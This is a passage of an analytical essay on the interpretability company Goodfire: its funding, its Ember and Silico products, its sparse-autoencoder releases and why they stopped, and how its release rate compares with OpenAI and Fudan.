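| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Ember |
| February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital | A "model design environment" |

In December 2024, Goodfire began selling Ember, which let customers use sparse autoencoders on two Llama models over the internet. Goodfire said early users included Apollo Research, the Japanese company Rakuten, and Haize Labs, which tests AI models for weaknesses. One demonstration strengthened the model's "refusal" latent whenever a prompt looked like a jailbreak. In another, a classifier using only three latents, including one for "gradual improvement", judged the tone of financial news correctly 75% of the time.

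By April 2025 Goodfire was describing Ember as a general platform for many kinds of AI model, and had added a note to the launch post calling the Llama version an early application. So about three months after Goodfire released its autoencoders in January, they were no longer central to the product.

Goodfire gave away more in its next release than in its first. On 15 April it published two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs 671 gigabytes of memory, nearly five times as much as Llama 3.3 70B at the usual precision. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* acknowledged that most independent researchers can't run it. The company therefore also uploaded databases of the passages in which each latent was most active, along with the reasoning dataset it had used for training.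 Goodfire had kept the labels for its January latents behind an API, but this time it released the material that anyone would need to write labels, and it put the instructions on GitHub instead of sending readers to Ember.

Goodfire also shared practical findings about steering R1. Steering didn't work from the first word of the model's reasoning, so researchers had to wait until R1 had finished a stock opening, in which it typically restates the question. If they turned a latent up too far, R1 sometimes went back to its original behaviour before it became incoherent, which Goodfire hadn't seen in other models. The company said that sparse autoencoders had known limitations and wouldn't solve interpretability.

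The timing of the R1 release looks more commercially motivated than its contents. Goodfire released the autoencoders two days before it announced the $50 million round, and it controlled both dates. The release gave anyone reading about the round a recent example of what the company could do, though it can't have helped to raise the money, because the investors must already have agreed to the terms. Anthropic was one of the investors, and Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable.

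According to Verdict, Goodfire also planned further research previews for language models, image processing and scientific modelling. It released something in each area within four months. The dates below show when the files were last updated on Hugging Face, so some may have appeared earlier.

| Last updated | Model studied | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning model |
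| 27 May 2025 | SDXL-Turbo | Image generator |
| 18 June 2025 | Evo 2 | Genomics model from the Arc Institute |
| 8 August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's open-weight language model |

Judging by the file names, each of these covers a single layer or site, as the first two autoencoders did. The SDXL-Turbo autoencoder accompanied Paint With Ember, a free drawing program in which users place concepts on a canvas and the model fills in the picture. Goodfire's *Painting with Concepts* invited readers to try the program and to use the open autoencoder. These releases display well how many kinds of model Goodfire could handle, and the company had already told the press to expect such a display.

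### When the releases stopped

After August 2025, Goodfire uploaded no further trained models to Hugging Face for at least the next year. The only new item on its page was a set of recorded activations, apparently from a robotics model, that it published in mid-2026. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the four later releases had fallen at random in the 20 months after January 2025, the probability that all of them would fall in the first seven is

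$$\left(\tfrac{7}{20}\right)^4 \approx 0.015$$

or about one in 67. Something at the company probably changed that summer.

Goodfire's work for customers fits the dates better than its switch to a new product. Ember had already become a general platform in April, before most of the releases, and Goodfire didn't withdraw the old service until February 2026, when it added a notice to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that its demo interface and API were deprecated. The customer work includes a partnership with Radical AI on materials science, announced in July 2025, one on genomic medicine, announced in September, and a system built with Rakuten to detect personal information, which Goodfire described in October. A company that studies other organisations' models usually can't publish what it trains on them, and the staff who do that work have less time for anything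 else.

The demands of commercial work explain the end of Goodfire's public releases better than a loss of faith in autoencoders like that of Google DeepMind's team. The system for Rakuten used classifiers built on sparse autoencoders more than two months after Goodfire's last public release, so the company evidently still thought the method good enough for a paying customer. Goodfire may also have lost faith in the method, and titles on its research page such as "Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?" partly support this.

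Goodfire also didn't maintain the files it had already published. Hugging Face shows no change to either Llama autoencoder since 11 January 2025, the day after their release. The company didn't add the labels even after it retired the API, when it no longer had a commercial reason to withhold them. This neglect counts clearly against the community reading.

### Silico, science and basic research

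In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced the $150 million round and described two kinds of work. The first, which Goodfire calls intentional design, is helping organisations find out what their models have learned and change it during training. Goodfire said it had halved one language model's hallucinations this way. The second is scientific discovery. Goodfire had studied a model built by the company Prima Mente and reported a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It listed the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and Microsoft as partners, and invited applications from "a few select design partners".

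Goodfire's current product, Silico, is a platform with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Anyone with an API key could use Ember, but Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* asks visitors to request access. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with the chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, puts the enterprise price at $1,000 per person per month and says that research projects with Goodfire's own staff can easily reach seven figures. A doctoral student would pay $12,000 a year at the enterprise price. Silico is aimed at companies that train their own models, and free autoencoders for Llama do little to attract them. If Goodfire released its autoencoders as marketing, we would therefore expect such releases to end at about this stage.

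Goodfire's fellowship programme, announced in October 2025, did more for the company than for outsiders. Goodfire paid the fellows and covered their computing costs, but they had to work full time in its San Francisco office for three months on the company's research directions. Each had to produce something tangible, such as a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure, and the best could move on to permanent jobs. Anthropic also recruits through its fellowship, but its fellows had led the project that gave outsiders free circuit-tracing software.

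Goodfire continued to publish research, which is the best evidence against the obvious conclusion that it released autoencoders to advertise Ember and stopped when it had something else to sell. Its research page has 16 entries for all of 2025 and 18 for January to 11 June 2026, although one of the 18 summarizes another. Several entries are on subjects far from anything the company sells.

One of these, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire published in May 2026, doesn't use sparse autoencoders at all. It splits the model's weights into simple pieces instead of splitting its activity into latents. In simplified form, the method writes a weight matrix $W$ as a sum of pieces $U_c$ and then tests what happens when some of them are turned down:

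$$W = \sum_c U_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c, \qquad 0 \le m_c \le 1$$

For a given input, the method identifies the few pieces that matter and keeps their $m_c$ at 1. The model's output should stay the same however far the other pieces are turned down. An adversary, which is a search procedure, tests this by looking for the settings most likely to change the output. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to the same number. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly count both as irrelevant. The adversary would remove only one, and the output would change.

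Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small, and said it also worked on attention layers, where autoencoders and transcoders had worked poorly. They considered it more or less ready for larger models. One reader of their post doubted this because the method seems to assume that each piece matters for only a few tokens, whereas the circuits behind something like deception might be active much of the time. Goodfire had already published the software for the previous version of the method.

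Decomposing a toy-sized model had little commercial value in 2026, so this work is real evidence that Goodfire cares about research for its own sake, as its funding announcement claims. But basic research also attracts the staff and investors that such a company needs, and this work is only weak evidence of why Goodfire released the autoencoders of January 2025. Even if Goodfire was sincere about science all along, it could have released those two files mainly to bring people to Ember. The R1 databases are better evidence that it wanted to help outsiders, because they took extra work, were meant for people who couldn't run the model, and didn't direct anyone to the paid service.

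### Counting further releases

The table compares the three institutions by how often each published trained weights for interpretability after its first release. It runs to the end of September 2026 and includes only the releases described above, so the counts are minimums. It leaves out gpt-oss, which OpenAI didn't make for interpretability.

| Institution | Later releases | Years counted | Releases per year |
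|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 (weight-sparse transformers) | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Fudan | 2 (Llama Scope R1, Lorsa) | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Goodfire | 4 (R1, SDXL-Turbo, Evo 2, gpt-oss-20b) | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The ranking is the reverse of what one might expect from the institutions' budgets, and the company with the most openly commercial announcement comes first. But the measure is too crude to support strong conclusions, because it counts an autoencoder from a hackathon the same as a whole suite. By the same count, Google DeepMind would have one later release, Gemma Scope 2, in 2.2 years, or about 0.5 a year. That is almost the same as OpenAI's figure, even though Gemma Scope 2 contains thousands of autoencoders and transcoders.

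Differences in budget distort the comparison. Goodfire had raised $207 million by February 2026, and interpretability was its whole business. At OpenAI a small team had to compete with the company's other work, and at Fudan a few academics and students shared whatever computing they could get. Two releases from Fudan may therefore reflect a stronger commitment than four from Goodfire. Staff also moved between institutions, so part of what looks like one institution's priorities may be the interests of a few people who changed employers. OpenAI lost two senior researchers on its paper before the count began, while Goodfire's chief scientist came from Google DeepMind and Cammarata came from OpenAI.

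Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, from September 2026, recalls that people lost confidence in sparse autoencoders over the same period, in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A latent that seemed to represent God might turn out to be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. An institution that published fewer autoencoders after that may simply have stopped believing that outsiders needed them.

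Cammarata's essay of October 2026 gave a further reason for doubt. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his example of a neuron that responds to both fox faces and the fronts of cars, which he reinterpreted as a detector of pointed things. In 2023, at OpenAI, he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he now estimated from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the dispute is about what counts as one meaning. thezvi also warned against comparing his old and new figures directly. If Cammarata is even partly right, releasing fewer new autoencoders would be a sensible response to the science and little evidence of how generous the labs are.

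The count also depends on the period. From September 2025 onwards, OpenAI has one release of trained weights and Goodfire has none.
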